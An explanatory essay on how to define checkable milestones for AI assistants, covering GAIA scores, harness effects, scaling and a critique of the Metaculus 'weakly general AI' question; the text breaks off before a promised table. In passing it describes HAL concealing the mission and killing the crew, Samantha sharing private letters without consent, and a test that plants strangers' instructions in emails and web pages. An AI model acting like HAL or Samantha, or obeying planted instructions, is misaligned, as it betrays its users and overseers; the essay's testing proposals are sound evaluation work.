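# Measurable milestones for general-purpose AI assistants, and what would confirm scaling

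## Assistants, milestones and the scaling hypothesis: the background

A general-purpose AI assistant is a system that takes requests in ordinary language on any everyday or office subject and answers them, or acts on them with tools such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or an email account. Researchers want to know how good these systems are and whether the scaling hypothesis explains their improvement. The hypothesis is that applying more computation and more data to general learning methods keeps producing more capable systems. To answer both questions, researchers need milestones, which are stated achievements with a test, a pass mark and a judge, so that it is clear at any date whether a system has reached them.

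In November 2023, researchers at Meta, AutoGPT and Hugging Face (a company that hosts open models and datasets) released GAIA, a set of 466 questions for AI assistants. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote in *GAIA* that solving the set "would represent a milestone in AI research". People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly. By April 2026, Steel.dev's *GAIA*, a third-party tracker, listed two systems scoring just above the human figure, and Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* lists an entry from 3 June 2026 at 93.36%.

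Opinions differ on what that achievement means. Mialon and colleagues had argued that artificial general intelligence depends on a system being as robust as the average person on such questions, and that a system able to solve GAIA would arguably count as a "competent General AI", one level above ChatGPT on a published scale. Later interpretations are more modest. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats GAIA as a test of retrieval. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025) introduced a successor in which the assistant has to change calendars and send messages on a simulated phone. It reported that search and instruction following were "not a good proxy" for tasks closer to real life. GPT-5, the best model in those first tests, reached only 42% on the new benchmark, according to *GAIA2*.

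One problem is that the abstract of the 2023 paper does not say what percentage counts as "solved" or limit the number of tries, and the leaderboard shows only each entrant's best run. The other is that the record entry of June 2026 combined four models from four developers, inside software that a fifth company wrote.

### Model, harness and product

The model is the trained network. It takes in text, and often images, and produces text, but it cannot open a web page on its own. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. The product is what a user uses, which is a model in a harness with default settings that the company can change from one week to the next.

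People often run these together, since all of them may carry the same brand name. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* is explicit that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating "the harness and the model working together". (The same post also uses the term "evaluation harness" for something else, the software that hands out the tasks and grades the results.)

The harness can greatly affect a model's score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on the same public questions from GAIA's two easier levels, with three attempts at each question. One harness was a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before using any tool. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of the two levels, the best harness beat the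 worst by 28 percentage points when Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software defect, and by 14 points when he counted them as failures. For GPT-5.5 on the same questions, the gap was 6 points. Before collecting any data, Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most from the structured harnesses on the harder questions.

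This is a preprint by one independent researcher, who switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money. The plain loop also had a different browsing tool from the other two, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than the planning. That distinction hardly matters for setting a milestone, because the tools are also part of the harness.

The rise in GAIA scores partly reflects software engineering, not just scaling. GPT-5, one of the four models in the June 2026 entry, was already in Hugging Face's tests in September 2025. The entry's score therefore plausibly owes more to nine further months of work on harnesses, and to combining models, than to training a bigger model. Steel.dev warns that the top GAIA scores usually cannot be credited to a single base model.

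A product can also get worse while its underlying model stays the same. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of thinking because long waits made the program look frozen. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered performance on one of its evaluations by 3%. None of these changes affected the API, the interface that outside developers call directly. Two people who tested "Claude Opus 4.6" in late March, one through the API and one in Claude Code, could therefore have honestly reported different results.

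A milestone therefore has to name what it tests. A test of whether ordinary people have a capable assistant should use the product with its default settings on a stated date. A test of what current technology can do at its best can use any harness and any mixture of models. A test of scaling calls for comparing models in the same harness, but Starace's results suggest that no single harness is neutral. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the harder questions with the plan-first design, while Opus did best on the easier ones with the plain loop. Testing each model in several harnesses and publishing all the scores is more expensive but probably fairer.

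### Where the compute goes

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, many billions of times over. After each guess, a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to make the next guess slightly better. The loss is the model's average error on this task. Developers measure it on text held back from training, so that memorising passages does not lower it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text.

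This stage is pre-training, and "scaling" at first meant mostly this. Compute now goes to two further places.

Reinforcement learning follows pre-training. The model attempts tasks, a checker scores the outcome, and training strengthens whatever led to success. *ARE* (2025), Meta Superintelligence Labs' paper on the platform behind Gaia2, calls scaling this stage "a promising path towards continuous model improvements". When software can verify the result, for example by checking whether code runs, developers no longer need a separate model to judge the answers, so the method is easier to scale. The Meta group sees the supply of varied and realistic training environments as the bottleneck. Reinforcement learning adds to training compute, but its gains appear in task success and may barely show in loss on held-out text.

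Thinking time can be increased after training without changing any parameters. The model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and the user or developer decides how much. Anthropic says that longer thinking in Claude Code generally gives better output but takes more time and reaches usage limits sooner. The benefit is uneven in practice. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many models through common harnesses, recorded 64.2% on GAIA's public questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a high thinking setting and 56.4% without thinking. In the same harness, OpenAI's o4-mini scored lower on its high setting (54.5%) than on its low setting (58.2%). Two pairs of results cannot support a general rule, but they show that a milestone that doesn't specify the thinking setting leaves the score uncertain by several points.

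Confusing these three uses of compute leads to bad arguments about scaling. *ARE*, for instance, plots how many Gaia2 scenarios each model completes as the spending limit per scenario rises, and every curve flattens out. Because those curves measure the effect of money spent at the time of use, in one simple harness, they are at most weak evidence about what a model with ten times the pre-training would do. Likewise, a better score from longer thinking does not show that more pre-training still improves models.

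### Where the scaling hypothesis came from

The scaling hypothesis grew out of an observation about the history of AI. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton looked back over seventy years of research in the field. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) summarises his argument that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, programs that drew on human knowledge did well for a while, but general methods of learning and search then overtook them by using the growing supply of compute.

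Sutton's lesson described a pattern in past events but gave no numerical predictions. Measurements of loss made such predictions possible. By 2017 researchers had found that error in vision, audio and language tasks fell along a regular curve as training grew. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published such curves for language models, relating loss to compute, data and parameters. The curves were immediately useful to engineers, who could compare designs on small models and expect the best one to still perform well at large size.

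In May 2020 OpenAI released the paper on GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that most people were disappointed to see such a huge expense produce only moderate gains on benchmarks. His essay "The Scaling Hypothesis", written that year, took the opposite view, and in the 2022 sequel he maintained that "the curves have not bent".

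The scaling hypothesis is that existing general learning methods, given more compute and data, will keep producing abilities that people care about without a new idea for each one. The measured scaling curves concern prediction error, so the step from lower error to new abilities is a separate claim. The usual argument for that step, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin take from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, is that a system cannot predict text very well unless it has captured something of the world that produced the text. This inference is plausible, but measurements of prediction error cannot establish it.

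Some critics of the scaling hypothesis think ability depends more on an algorithm's design than on its size, and expect the loss curves to flatten. Others question the tests. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that the GPT models' arithmetic skill seems to appear suddenly when scoring is all-or-nothing, and that the jump disappears when almost-right answers earn partial credit. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object on logical grounds: a prediction that new abilities will emerge can never turn out false if it doesn't specify which ones or when.

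Some supporters of scaling doubt that it is enough for every task. *ARE*, a paper from Meta, predicted fast progress on Gaia2 as a whole, but said that the parts that depend on timing and on work with other agents would need "some modeling effort beyond scaling training". This is perhaps the most useful of these objections, because it names the tasks on which scaling alone should fall short.

### Milestone, benchmark score and forecast

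A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The resulting score, such as the 93.36% on GAIA, depends on how attempts are counted. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From? (2026)* corrects a company's earlier report that its agent Leni scored 77.6% on GAIA's public questions. The earlier figure used the best of three runs on the easiest level and a single run on the middle one. Under a rule fixed in advance, with one counted attempt per task, the score fell to 75.2%. A difference of that size would matter little in a ranking, but it would determine whether the agent met a pass mark of 76%.

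Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best systems all score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's survey of AI, observes that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. Hugging Face has closed its leaderboard for GAIA's public questions as "no longer informative".

A milestone stays useful after that because what matters is when a system first reached it. A milestone based on GAIA could require a single named model, in a published harness, to answer at least 92% of the withheld questions correctly on its first submission, as judged by Hugging Face's scorer. The June 2026 entry would fail because it used four models. Two people who accept this wording should have little trouble agreeing on whether a system meets it, though others may find it too strict or think 92% is the wrong threshold. For individual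 test tasks, Anthropic likewise recommends that two experts working separately should reach the same pass-or-fail verdict.

A forecast adds a claim about the future, with a date and preferably a probability. In 2022 Gwern predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that over the next two years the large technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT's success then pushed those companies to give the public access, and in a later note he calls this his "most important wrong prediction". The error does not count against scaling, because the prediction was about how cautious companies would be, not what larger models could do.

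GAIA has a similar gap. Mialon and colleagues linked solving the benchmark to levels of general intelligence. For the same result to be evidence about scaling, someone would have had to predict in 2023 how much of the gain should come from larger training runs, and state what score from a single model in a fixed harness would count against that prediction.

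## What the assistants of fiction can do, as a list of requirements

Anyone who writes a milestone must first choose the competence it should measure. GAIA measures question answering. Most people have a broader idea of an assistant, much of it from films and television. In *Tea, Earl Grey, hot!*, a University of Toronto news article about a study of *Star Trek*, the computer scientist Cosmin Munteanu says that even people who are not fans absorb the programme's expectations through the media. Breaking those expectations into separate requirements is a reasonable way to find out what people want an assistant to do.

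Four fictional assistants together illustrate most of the requirements. The ship's computer in *Star Trek* runs the starship Enterprise and responds to whoever speaks to it. HAL 9000, in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter with two astronauts awake on board. Samantha, in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), is an operating system that a lonely man named Theodore installs and carries in his shirt pocket. JARVIS, in *Iron Man* (2008), runs the house and workshop of the engineer Tony Stark.

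A fifth example is *Knowledge Navigator*, a short film Apple made in 1987 about the computer it hoped someone would eventually build. A professor opens a folding tablet and talks to an assistant in a bow tie, who reads out his messages and helps him prepare a lecture. The film is closer to an advertisement than a drama, so it shows tasks that Apple expected customers to want done.

### Studies of HAL and the Enterprise computer

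In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001*, HAL becomes operational on 12 January 1997. The computer scientist David Stork marked the date with a collection of essays, *HAL's Legacy* (1997), with a specialist writing on each of HAL's abilities. Murray Campbell, who helped build IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, wrote about HAL's chess. Other chapters cover speech, vision, planning, emotion and common sense. Stork wrote about lip-reading, which HAL does in the only scene that Clarke had thought technologically implausible for 2001.

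Stork concluded that computers had matched or passed HAL at narrowly defined tasks such as chess, but fell far short in open-ended areas such as understanding language and common sense. That division is useful, but he applied it loosely. He listed speech and planning among the abilities that computers had matched, although the same chapter calls natural-sounding speech an unsolved problem and says that planning programs struggled even with stacking blocks. "Speech" can mean a single clear word or a whole talk with the right stresses, and whether computers had matched HAL depends on which is meant. A one-word requirement is therefore too vague without a test.

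Campbell's chapter analyzes the roughly thirty seconds that the audience sees of HAL's chess game against the astronaut Frank Poole. He traced the moves to a game between two undistinguished players in Hamburg in 1913, and argued that HAL plays like a person. Early in the game HAL makes a move that is not the best available but sets a trap for someone of Poole's strength, and later it wins without taking the quickest checkmate. Deep Blue, which calculated its moves as if its opponent would always find the best reply, would have done neither. The argument is ingenious, but Kubrick gave HAL a game that humans had played, so its human style is not evidence of how a machine with HAL's other abilities would play.

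*Tea, Earl Grey, Hot* (2021), a paper by Benett Axtell and Munteanu at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, used a much larger sample, drawn from *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994). Axtell read 69,355 lines of transcript and found 1,372 exchanges between characters and the ship's computers, including those that run the lifts and the food dispensers. She sorted the exchanges into seven categories: commands, questions, statements, passwords, wake-up words, comments and conversation. A long series suited the purpose because it includes dull requests as well as spectacular ones.

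According to a University of Toronto paper, 95% of the exchanges were brief and functional rather than conversational. People in the lift just say "Deck Five". In the episode "Q Who" (1989), a new ensign says please to a food dispenser, and the chief engineer remarks that people on board don't usually do that. The paper also reports that the exchanges depend heavily on context, combine speech with other ways of using the computer, and often get no spoken reply.

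The scripts are weak evidence for Axtell's suggestion that people may not want humanlike conversation from a computer, though the suggestion may be right. Writers have to fit a story into about 45 minutes, so they have good reason to keep orders to the lift short. The count also gives an order for tea the same weight as an analysis of an unknown life form. The team published its data, so other researchers can check the coding. Stevens's *Comparing Voice User Interfaces* lists the contents as the episode, the speaker, the line, its type and the computer's response.

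### Eight requirements and their scenes

The list below contains the eight abilities that get something done for a character, succeed or fail in a way an onlooker could see, and appear in at least two of the five works.

Natural spoken conversation has to include both long talks, like the hours Theodore and Samantha spend joking and interrupting each other, and short commands, like the two-word orders the Enterprise crew mostly give. It also has to work for people with no training. In *Star Trek IV* (1986), the engineer Scott visits the twentieth century, picks up a computer mouse and speaks into it. Hackaday's *Be Careful What You Ask For Voice Control* (2025) lists this scene among those that made talking to computers seem obviously better than typing.

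An assistant must answer questions correctly and admit when no answer is available. In the *Next Generation* episode "Remember Me" (1990), Dr Crusher's crewmates vanish one after another, and the computer insists that she has always been alone on the ship. She asks whether she could carry out the ship's mission by herself, and the computer says no. When she asks why she is then the only crew member, it replies that the information is not available. An invented reason would have been less useful to her, though more soothing.

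The requirement to run errands across other people's software comes from *Knowledge Navigator* and *Her*. Apple's assistant searches academic journals and tries to reach one of the professor's colleagues, and Samantha sends a selection of Theodore's letters to a publisher. Such errands hardly appear in the older works. Stork points out that *2001* doesn't explore computer networks, and that its astronauts take notes on clipboards. HAL and the Enterprise computer operate equipment that belongs to a single organisation, whereas an office worker's airline, bank and calendar belong to different companies, none of which has agreed to help the assistant.

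Apple's film also has a scene about memory, in which the professor half remembers an article from years earlier and gets its author's name slightly wrong, and the assistant works out which one he means. HAL's trap for Poole suggests that HAL remembers its user too, since Campbell takes it as a sign that HAL knows how well Poole plays. However, finding an old document is easier than remembering a person. Samantha reads years of Theodore's email within moments of starting up, which takes search rather than memory. A test of memory should depend on things the user said months ago and never wrote down.

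HAL also acts unasked. It breaks off a conversation with the mission commander, Dave Bowman, to report that a part of the ship's antenna will fail within 72 hours. The warning is easy to check because it names the part and sets a deadline. It appears to be wrong, since the astronauts bring the part inside and find no fault. JARVIS gives a correct warning on the first long flight of Stark's armoured suit, when it tells him about a dangerous build-up of ice shortly before the suit loses power. TechRadar's *5 things AI does in movies and TV I'm still waiting on* credits Samantha and JARVIS with the subtler ability to read a person's mood and adjust the lights or music to suit it. A judge can't easily check whether an assistant has read a mood correctly, but the user can say whether an interruption was welcome.

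Acting unasked conflicts with keeping to what the user authorised. Samantha sends Theodore's letters to the publisher without consulting him, and the film treats this as a gift because the publisher loves them. But Theodore writes the letters for paying customers, who never agreed to see their private feelings in a book. If one of them had complained, the same act would look like a serious breach. It makes sense to test the two requirements on the same tasks, because an assistant can usually meet the first alone by doing everything it can think of, or the second alone by doing nothing unasked.

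The same requirement covers instructions from strangers. When a journalist who has spent the night at Stark's house touches a control panel, JARVIS tells her that she has no authorisation. The Enterprise computer does worse in "Brothers" (1990), where the android Data takes control of the ship by imitating Captain Picard's voice. HAL's refusal to let Bowman back into the spacecraft is harder to classify, because mission control had told HAL to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020) quotes a passage of the novel in which Clarke attributes HAL's mistakes to the conflict between truth and concealment. Nobody had authorised HAL to kill the crew, but the case shows that a test has to state whose instructions take priority when two legitimate users disagree.

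The clearest scene of a long project is again in *Iron Man*. Stark approves a design for his suit, JARVIS estimates five hours for the assembly, and Stark goes to a party while the machines build it. HAL has a much longer assignment, running almost every system on an eighteen-month voyage. A count of dialogue such as Axtell's mostly misses projects like these, because one sentence can start months of work.

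Picard's order of "Tea, Earl Grey, hot" is a familiar example of a request that requires action in the physical world. Fiction makes this requirement look easier to meet than it is, because the assistants have purpose-built equipment: HAL has pods, JARVIS has assembly arms, and the Enterprise has a machine that produces both the tea and the cup. A fair test would have the assistant make tea in an ordinary kitchen.

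| Requirement | Scene | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Natural spoken conversation | Theodore's talks with Samantha | People with no instructions talk through a task in a noisy room, interrupting and correcting themselves. An observer counts how often they have to repeat or rephrase. |
| 2. Correct answers, and admitting ignorance | Crusher questions the computer in "Remember Me" | The examiner mixes answerable questions with ones that no available record can settle, and counts right answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance separately. |
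| 3. Errands across other people's software | The professor's assistant searches journals and contacts a colleague | The assistant books, changes and cancels appointments on several unrelated companies' sites. The examiner checks the companies' records, not the assistant's report. |
| 4. Memory of the user over months | The professor's half-remembered article | The user mentions facts in conversation and later corrects some of them. Months afterwards, a new task depends on the corrected version. |
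| 5. Acting unasked at the right moment | HAL's warning about the antenna | Before the trial, the user seals a list of events that would justify an interruption. The examiner counts timely warnings, missed events and needless interruptions. |
| 6. Finishing long projects unsupervised | JARVIS builds the suit during the party | After one briefing, the assistant works without help on a project that would take a skilled person weeks. Experts judge the result without knowing who produced it. |
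| 7. Keeping to what it was authorised to do, and ignoring strangers' instructions | JARVIS and the journalist; Data's imitation of Picard | The user writes down the permissions. The examiner plants other people's instructions in emails, web pages and voice calls, then searches the logs for any action outside the permissions. |
| 8. Acting in the physical world | Picard's tea | The assistant makes a hot drink with ordinary equipment in a kitchen that is new to it. |

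The examiner needs to use new questions and errands in each test rather than repeat the original scene, because a program could get through a known script without understanding any of it. In *HAL's Legacy*, the AI researcher Roger Schank described how a few simple tricks could reproduce some of HAL's conversation. Stork gives the example of recorded stories that play whenever someone asks a suitable question.

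### Consciousness, love and plot convenience

The list omits some of the most memorable things about these characters. *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025) describes HAL as conscious and self-determined, and Samantha as a machine that falls in love with a human, but a judge would not know what to look for from either description. Bowman says in *2001* that nobody can truthfully answer whether HAL has real feelings, and nobody could judge whether a milestone that depends on such a question had been met. Rosalind Picard's chapter in *HAL's Legacy* discusses both the emotions HAL seems to have and its ability to recognise emotion in the crew. Recognising a user's emotions, by contrast with having them, affects whether a conversation goes well or an interruption is welcome, so the tests for those two requirements already cover it.

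Writers invent some abilities only because the plot needs them. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Make It So* (2022) describes *The Next Generation* as a series of character moments and ethical dilemmas held together by technical-sounding talk, which keeps viewers from worrying about the plot. When the Enterprise computer can suddenly analyse something no one has seen before, the writers may simply have needed to resolve the episode. An ability must therefore appear in two works to be included in the list, although this is a rough filter because screenwriters borrow from each other.

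### Scripts have no failure rate

An assistant in a scene succeeds once, because the writer decided it would, so the scene can't show how often it would succeed if a hundred people made the same request. Endres and Frieß observe in *Fiction meets fact* that technology in films either works flawlessly or goes wrong in a way that demystifies it or moves the plot along. The first time Picard orders his Earl Grey, in "Contagion" (1989), the machine gives him a potted plant because an alien program has infected the ship. Real software also fails on ordinary days, for dull reasons that are of little use to a writer.

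Axtell and Munteanu's larger sample doesn't remove this bias, because the Enterprise computer's success rate across their 1,372 exchanges would still reflect how often the writers needed it to do what the crew asked. The choice of abilities is also biased. Endres and Frieß note that speech interfaces are popular with filmmakers because they impress audiences and cost little to stage. Voice may feature in all five works partly because it is cheap to film. Filling in an expenses form hardly features at all, though many users would probably value it more.

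The characters' trust in their assistants can't replace measurement either. Campbell asks how anyone can know from part of one game that HAL plays chess well, and his answer relies on Poole, who resigns without checking the checkmate that HAL announces. Poole should have checked, because HAL describes one move incorrectly, saying "Queen to Bishop Three" instead of "Bishop Six". Campbell cannot tell whether Kubrick planted the mistake or missed it. The closest *2001* comes to a reliability figure is HAL's claim to be "foolproof and incapable of error", and the film never gives a number of trials.

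## Writing a milestone that can be checked

The eight tests based on fiction are still sketches. The errands test, for example, doesn't specify a number of appointments, a pass mark or a date, so two honest examiners could watch the same assistant and disagree about whether it had passed.

In 2023 Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, proposed four criteria for a good milestone. It should be clear and easy to evaluate. It should relate to something important, such as a crucial ability or an effect on the economy. It should not rely on a proxy, an easier-to-score task that stands in for the competence people care about. And it should have no degenerate solution, meaning a way to meet the milestone as written without that competence. Newman listed about a dozen candidates but admitted that many were only partly worked out, because he found it hard to be precise without leaving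 a loophole.

### Proxy tasks and degenerate solutions

Newman's oldest example of a proxy is chess. In the early days of computing, people wanted to know whether a machine could think, but nobody knew how to measure that. Chess seemed a good substitute because it is easy to score and appears to need reasoning. People later found that a program can play well by searching through possible moves and applying rules of thumb to the positions, without being able to reason about anything else.

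The bar exam, which American lawyers take before they can practise, failed as a milestone in a similar way. Newman argued that GPT-4 could pass it by drawing on an enormous amount of training text, while lacking the memory, factual accuracy and reliable extended reasoning that legal work requires. The exam is still reasonable for people, because someone who passes it can almost certainly also remember next week what a client said today. Examiners would need to test an AI system for that separately.

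Newman therefore preferred real tasks with economic value. He pointed out that forecasters had often been too pessimistic about artificial tasks but too optimistic about self-driving cars, and he doubted this was a coincidence. Cars are only one case, though, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

A milestone based on a real task can still be met in a trivial way. A milestone for the first published book by an AI would have been met in 1984, when a program called Racter produced *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, 120 pages of stories, aphorisms and imagined conversations. Readers were interested because a computer had written it, not because it was good. An AI could also make its first accepted contribution to an open-source project by correcting a spelling mistake. Any milestone that requires only one success can be met by a fluke like these, so it is usually better to require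 success on a given share of many randomly chosen tasks.

Two of Newman's proposals do this. One is to sample open tickets, the bug reports and requests waiting in software projects' queues, and count how many of the AI's fixes the maintainers accept. The other is to count how many job requests an AI can fulfil on a marketplace such as Fiverr. Newman also raised the main objection, which is that once AI can handle a kind of task, people will use it to clear those tasks, and the ones left will mostly be those AI can't do.

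A made-up example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose an assistant can fix 600 of the 1,000 tickets in a queue, so it scores 60%. The projects use it to clear those 600, and 200 new tickets arrive, with the same mix as the original queue. A better assistant then comes out that can fix 70% of the original mix, including a quarter of the tickets the first one couldn't. It fixes 100 of the 400 leftover tickets and 140 of the 200 new ones, so it scores only 40% (240 of 600).

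Newman considered freezing a set of tickets on a given day, but the maintainers who would judge the fixes can't be kept the same, and the solutions may later appear in training data. Sampling only tickets nobody has tried to fix would help somewhat, although people may stop posting easy requests once they can have an AI handle them.

### The parts of a specification

A complete specification first identifies the system, its settings, and whether several models may work together. It then defines the population of tasks from which the examiner draws. For example, "all tickets opened on these fifty projects in March" defines a population, but "typical software problems" lets the examiner choose easy ones.

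The specification then lists the help and tools the system may use. Newman's milestone for a household robot is a good model. The robot has to do laundry, clean up and cook a meal in several unfamiliar houses, and it may have about as much support as a house-sitter would need, such as a short talk with the owner about where things are. His milestone for writing a good novel allows no human editor, although most human novelists have one, because nobody could tell how much of an edited novel was the AI's.

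The human baseline is how well a specified group of people did on the same tasks, and it should also state what tools and how much time they had. GAIA's 92%, for instance, is hard to interpret without knowing who the people were. The pass mark can be a fixed percentage, a comparison with the baseline, or both. It often has to be well below 100%, because some software maintainers reject every unsolicited fix, even a correct one.

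The number of attempts can matter as much as the pass mark. A system that succeeds on a fifth of its attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten, if the attempts are independent. The budget limits the money and time the system may spend on each task, because otherwise a pass could cost more than hiring a person.

The last three parts are the judge, the deadline, and a rule for what happens if the test disappears. The judge should be a named person or body, or one selected by a stated procedure. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, left the decision to agreement among "industry experts". One trader refused to bet on those terms, on the grounds that such experts are biased. A forecast can fail only if it has a deadline. Organisers can cancel a contest, and a company can withdraw a model before anyone repeats the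 test, so a specification should include a substitute or a rule that voids the milestone.

### The "weakly general AI" question, clause by clause

In January 2020, the forecasting website Metaculus opened a question on when the first "weakly general" AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. It is probably the best-known attempt to define general AI through particular tests. An earlier wording was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The question requires one unified system to pass four tests, which Metaculus describes as easy for a typical college-educated person.

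In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and decides which is the person. The system must "reliably" pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, from a former chatbot contest. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, which reconstructs the format from archived pages, the final had four judges and four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one bot and one person for 25 minutes, and a bot that fooled half the judges won silver. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and later ended the contest, so the prize no longer existed when the question opened.

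Four verdicts are too few to show reliability. Judges would pick a perfect imitator as the human half the time by chance, so it would win silver by fooling at least two of the four in only 69% of contests. A poor imitator that fooled each judge 23% of the time would still win silver in 23% of contests. Metaculus doesn't specify how many contests a system must win.

The best evidence on this clause comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (preprint 2025, journal 2026). They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. An interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and an AI system side by side, and then chose which was the person. Across 1,023 games, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang. With the same instructions,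 Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56%.

Those results depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers gave GPT-4.5 only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, its figure fell to 36%. This was not significantly better in either group of participants than the result for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which reached 23% overall. Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out how to do so. He also says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence, since the successful models won partly by making humanlike mistakes.

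The researchers later ran a 15-minute version with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The university reports that models also passed at that length. But Loebner judges had 25 minutes, and Metaculus's moderators have interpreted the clause to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators were not very adversarial. In the five-minute games, 61% of conversations included small talk and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange or tried known tricks for overriding a model's instructions. These tactics may work, or skilled interrogators may tend to use them. Familiarity with chatbots alone made no consistent difference.

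More time did not help judges in a Finnish test. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) set no time limit, and its 36 games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because Finnish makes up so little of its training data. Judges chose correctly in 17 games, chose incorrectly in 16, and were undecided in three. Many trusted colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and did worse when they relied on it.

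This is weaker evidence of a pass than the length suggests. The judges asked only about five questions each and had to answer someone else's questions at the same time. The study also counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is more likely with a small sample. Its figures are compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong. Jones and Bergen used the same kind of criterion but had many more games and showed that their interrogators could detect ELIZA.

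Judges sometimes do better than chance. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a two-minute online game with more than 1.5 million players, who correctly identified their partner 68% of the time overall and 60% when the partner was a bot. Players talked to one partner at a time, so the result isn't directly comparable. Together, the studies make it plausible that a well-prompted model would win a Loebner silver medal against ordinary judges, but they don't settle how it would do against expert ones.

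**Winograd questions.** The system must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande. A typical question says that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and asks what is too big. The designers hoped that answering would take common sense. People following the question generally regard this clause as met. In a February 2026 post reported by Blockchain News, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted only the Atari clause as outstanding. One possible objection is that a public set of questions may have been in a model's training data. The word "robust" seems meant to exclude that, but Metaculus doesn't define the word.

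The **SAT mathematics** milestone requires the system to reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working only from images of the pages. That was a score of 600 in 2016. The training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, although other mathematics problems are allowed. This restriction is the difficult part, because developers train language models on vast amounts of web text, which probably include more than ten such exams. To show compliance, a lab would have to search its data and publish the result, which is far more trouble than scoring 600. Mollick evidently didn't regard this as an obstacle, but a strict judge could.

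**Montezuma's Revenge.** The system must learn this old Atari game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms of the first level in less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The player moves through a pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding traps. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that an agent can finish the level after visiting only 15 of the rooms, so finishing it would not be enough to meet the milestone.

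The limit is hard to meet even for specialised programs. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares its own exploration method with an established one, Go-Explore. Its method reached the last of the 24 rooms in 60% of runs, and Go-Explore did so in 62%. The successful runs took a median of 43 million and 42 million frames respectively. At the usual 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, so a typical successful run took about twice the limit. It is also unclear what "learn" means for a language model that has already read guides to the game. Such a model might explore the rooms quickly because it already knows the map, which would seem to meet the wording of the milestone without the learning it is meant to test.

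Metaculus requires one unified system, which should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays a game. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. Reasonable judges could disagree about whether a general assistant meets it by writing and training a separate program to play the game, then reporting on that program's progress. The user deals only with the assistant, but a specialised program plays the game. This case is more likely to arise now than in 2020 because assistants can now write software.

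Under the earlier wording, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith settle any dispute by majority vote. A "confident credible statement" from the developers can settle the question without a demonstration. This makes the question easier to settle, but a company could meet the milestone with an announcement that outsiders can't check.

The question was still open on 26 July 2026. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* says it has been settled in spirit since 2020, and attributes the delay to the requirement that a unified system learn Montezuma's Revenge. That requirement is probably the main obstacle, though the disputes over expert judges and SAT training data could also delay a ruling. AI labs have little commercial reason to train their assistants on this game, so the requirement could remain unmet long after an assistant can do most of what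 people associate with general AI.

### Why the forecast moved later

Metaculus's forecasters have kept pushing back their expected date even as models improved. The table uses saved copies of Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and, for July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions. The median is the date by which forecasters collectively see a 50% chance of the question resolving.

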